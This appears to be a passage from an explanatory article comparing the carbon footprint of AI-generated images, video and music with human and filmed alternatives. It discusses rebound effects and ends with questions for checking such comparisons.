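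The industrial ecologist Stefan Pauliuk makes a more detailed case in the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*. Pauliuk expects AI to emit less per unit of output, but objects to using a person's footprint in the comparison, because it includes holiday flights, home heating and public services that have nothing to do with drawing. A standard assessment would instead count the office space the illustrator used. Pauliuk also points out that people generate many AI samples and select one, so one AI image does not replace one human image.

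In a later paper on text, Ren and colleagues, including three of the four original researchers, defend the method. They argue that an employer rents part of a person's life but pays a wage that supports all of it, so environmental accounts should also cover all of it. They also make a more cautious comparison, counting only electricity-related emissions on the human side. By that measure, a US writer producing a 500-word page accounts for 53 times the emissions of a 70-billion-parameter language model.

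The wage argument is a coherent way to divide responsibility for emissions, but it doesn't show what would change if AI did the work. The illustrator would still heat a home and eat dinner. The method spreads the illustrator's footprint evenly over the year, so it assigns 1.7 kg of emissions to an hour of sleep as well as to an hour of work. The only savings are emissions that stop when the job disappears, such as those from the computer and perhaps from commuting.

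The comparison also leaves out the person using the AI. Tomlinson and colleagues acknowledge that an American spending about a minute on a query has a footprint of 30 g by their method, about 15 times that of the AI. Adding the user changes the result dramatically. The table uses their emissions figures, with a 75-watt laptop, and takes the longer session from the architecture students mentioned earlier, who wrote about 39 prompts in 80 minutes:

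| What is counted | Human illustrator | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrator's whole footprint, but only the AI system | 5,500 g | 1.9 g | 2,900 |
| Whole footprint of both people, one minute and one image | 5,500 g | 30 g | 180 |
| Whole footprint of both people, 80 minutes and 39 images | 5,500 g | 2,360 g | 2.3 |
| Laptop for the illustrator, but only the AI system | 100 g | 1.9 g | 53 |
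| Laptops for both people, 80 minutes and 39 images | 100 g | 117 g | 0.9 |

The students were designing a building, so their session is only an example of longer creative work. With newer images at 0.63 Wh each, the last AI total would fall to about 52 g, half the illustrator's. AI can still have the lower footprint, but mostly because the person spends less time at a computer. LeCun's claim about working with a computer is wrong even by the paper's own numbers, because its laptop figure is about 50 times the AI figure, not thousands of times.

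Tomlinson told UC Irvine (2023) that AI is "a train wreck" next to a word processor but looks good next to a human collaborator. The result may also differ by task. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) cites earlier research by the same group, which found that language models were likely to emit about ten times as much as manual software development for comparable tasks.

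In February 2026, Sam Altman extended the comparison from human work to human upbringing, saying that training a human also takes a lot of energy, including 20 years of food (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026)). At 2,000 kilocalories a day, that food contains about 17 MWh. The low estimate for training the video model Seaweed-7B, 644 MWh, equals 20 years of food for about 38 people. But training the model doesn't save that energy, because people grow up and eat either way.

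### Video instead of a film shoot

Unnamed AI companies say that generated video has a smaller footprint than the shoots and travel of ordinary production, according to an MIT Technology Review passage quoted by Willison (2025). The passage calls the claim hard to test and says it ignores the extra video people might make if production became cheap. Willison also doubts that a five-second clip is comparable to a full film production.

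Generating an advertisement with AI can cause lower emissions than filming it. Flying one person across the Atlantic and back causes very roughly a tonne of emissions, while the 30-second advertisement that the agency fifty-five studied caused about 120 kg. If generating it had replaced a shoot that required one such flight, it would have saved about 880 kg.

That saving requires a shoot that would otherwise have happened. Many generated videos replace stock footage, a drawing or nothing at all. For a large group of videos, the average saving is:

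saving = share that replace a shoot × emissions of the shoot − emissions of generation

If a shoot causes one tonne of emissions and generating a video causes 120 kg, generation reduces total emissions only if more than 12% of the generated videos replace a shoot. If the team makes three times as many attempts and emissions rise in proportion, the threshold is 36%. If the alternative is a local shoot that causes 50 kg, generation increases emissions even when every video replaces a shoot.

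The generated footage also has to do the same job as the filmed footage. A generated street may be good enough for the background of an advertisement, but a documentary about that street still needs a camera crew. When a production films its actors anyway, generation avoids only part of the travel. The Carbon Trust studied a streaming scene of this kind, so its result doesn't show how much a production saves by cancelling a shoot.

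### Whether cheaper media means more media

Even if each generated video pollutes less than what it replaces, cheap production could increase total pollution by encouraging people to make more videos. When increased use cancels out some of the savings, economists call it a rebound effect. When it outweighs them, it is called the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that more efficient coal engines had increased Britain's coal use.

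*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) gives two conditions for a direct rebound: efficiency has to improve, and demand has to be elastic, meaning that people buy more when the price falls. The size of the response matters. Suppose a distilled model cuts the energy and price of a clip to a fiftieth. The elasticity in the table is the power to which that fiftyfold fall is raised to get the growth in clips:

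| Elasticity of demand | Growth in clips | Total energy compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 times | 14% |
| 1.0 | 50 times | 100% |
| 1.2 | 109 times | 219% |

All three rows show a rebound, but only the last shows a Jevons paradox. *Expert Assessment* (2025) says that AI companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in new markets and higher production, which would match the last row. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) warns against treating the paradox as a law, because the outcome depends on demand, what the new product replaces and other costs.

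Electricity can be a small part of a clip's price. At 10 cents per kWh, the electricity for a 100 Wh clip costs one cent, so halving it would barely change a price of 50 cents. The shorter GPU time that usually comes with lower energy use could reduce the price more. The time people need to write prompts and choose clips also limits how many they make.

*LatentStore* (2026) reports that Adobe's Firefly service grew from roughly 500 million images a month after its 2023 launch to over 2 billion a month by mid-2025. Energy per image would have had to fall by about three-quarters to keep total energy use constant, and Adobe has published no figures that would show whether it did. Efficiency alone can't explain the growth, since the product was new and its images were improving.

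In music, AI songs make up a much larger share of uploads than of listening. *90.000 chansons générées par IA chaque jour* (RTL, 2026) reports that Deezer, a French streaming service, was receiving 90,000 AI songs a day in July. AI songs had passed half of daily uploads for the first time, according to *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour* (Belfiore, 2026). But *Deezer, 하루 9만 곡 밀려드는 AI 음악 검색서 지운다* (송, 2026) reports that AI music made up only 1–3% of listening in October.

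This suggests that many AI songs add to human music rather than replace music people would have heard. However, Deezer is partly responsible for the listening share, because it has excluded more than 42 million AI tracks from its recommendations since it launched its detection tool (Wendel (2026), in *AI music toggle lets users filter content*).

Generating a large number of songs does not necessarily take much electricity. At 3.3 Wh each, the 90,000 songs uploaded each day would take about 300 kWh to generate. But uploads are a poor measure of how much people generate, since Suno alone was making about 78 times as many songs a day.

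Evidence from art websites is mixed. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (2024) found that the number of images labelled as AI on Reddit's art forums peaked in August 2022 and then declined. Comments suspecting AI rose months later, so people may have stopped labelling their images. *At the edge of a generative cultural precipice* (2024) found no clear overall trend in uploads to other art sites. Established artists uploaded less and junior artists uploaded more. The paper suggests that AI contributed to both changes but does not rule out other causes.

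*The environmental impact of ICT* cites both Google's reported efficiency gains, including a chip 2.7 times as efficient as its predecessor, and the company's warning that rising AI energy demand may make it harder to cut emissions. Total energy use can therefore grow despite large gains per task. Such growth is consistent with a rebound but doesn't prove one, because demand might have grown almost as fast without the gains. A proper test would compare how much similar users generate at different prices, and record the energy used and what they would have made otherwise. None of these sources reports such a test for images, video or music.

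### Questions to ask about a comparison

A reader can check most comparisons with a few questions:

1. Which model and settings does the energy figure describe, and is it a typical case or an extreme one?
2. Does the figure cover one output or a thousand, and does it include the rest of the server and the building?
3. How much energy does the phone charge, oven or other yardstick use, and who measured it?
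4. How many attempts did the finished work take?
5. Does the comparison count people, computers and training on both sides?
6. Would the activity that AI replaces have happened, and which of its emissions would stop?
7. If the claim concerns a total, does that total cover generated media or all AI, and how fast is the number of outputs growing?
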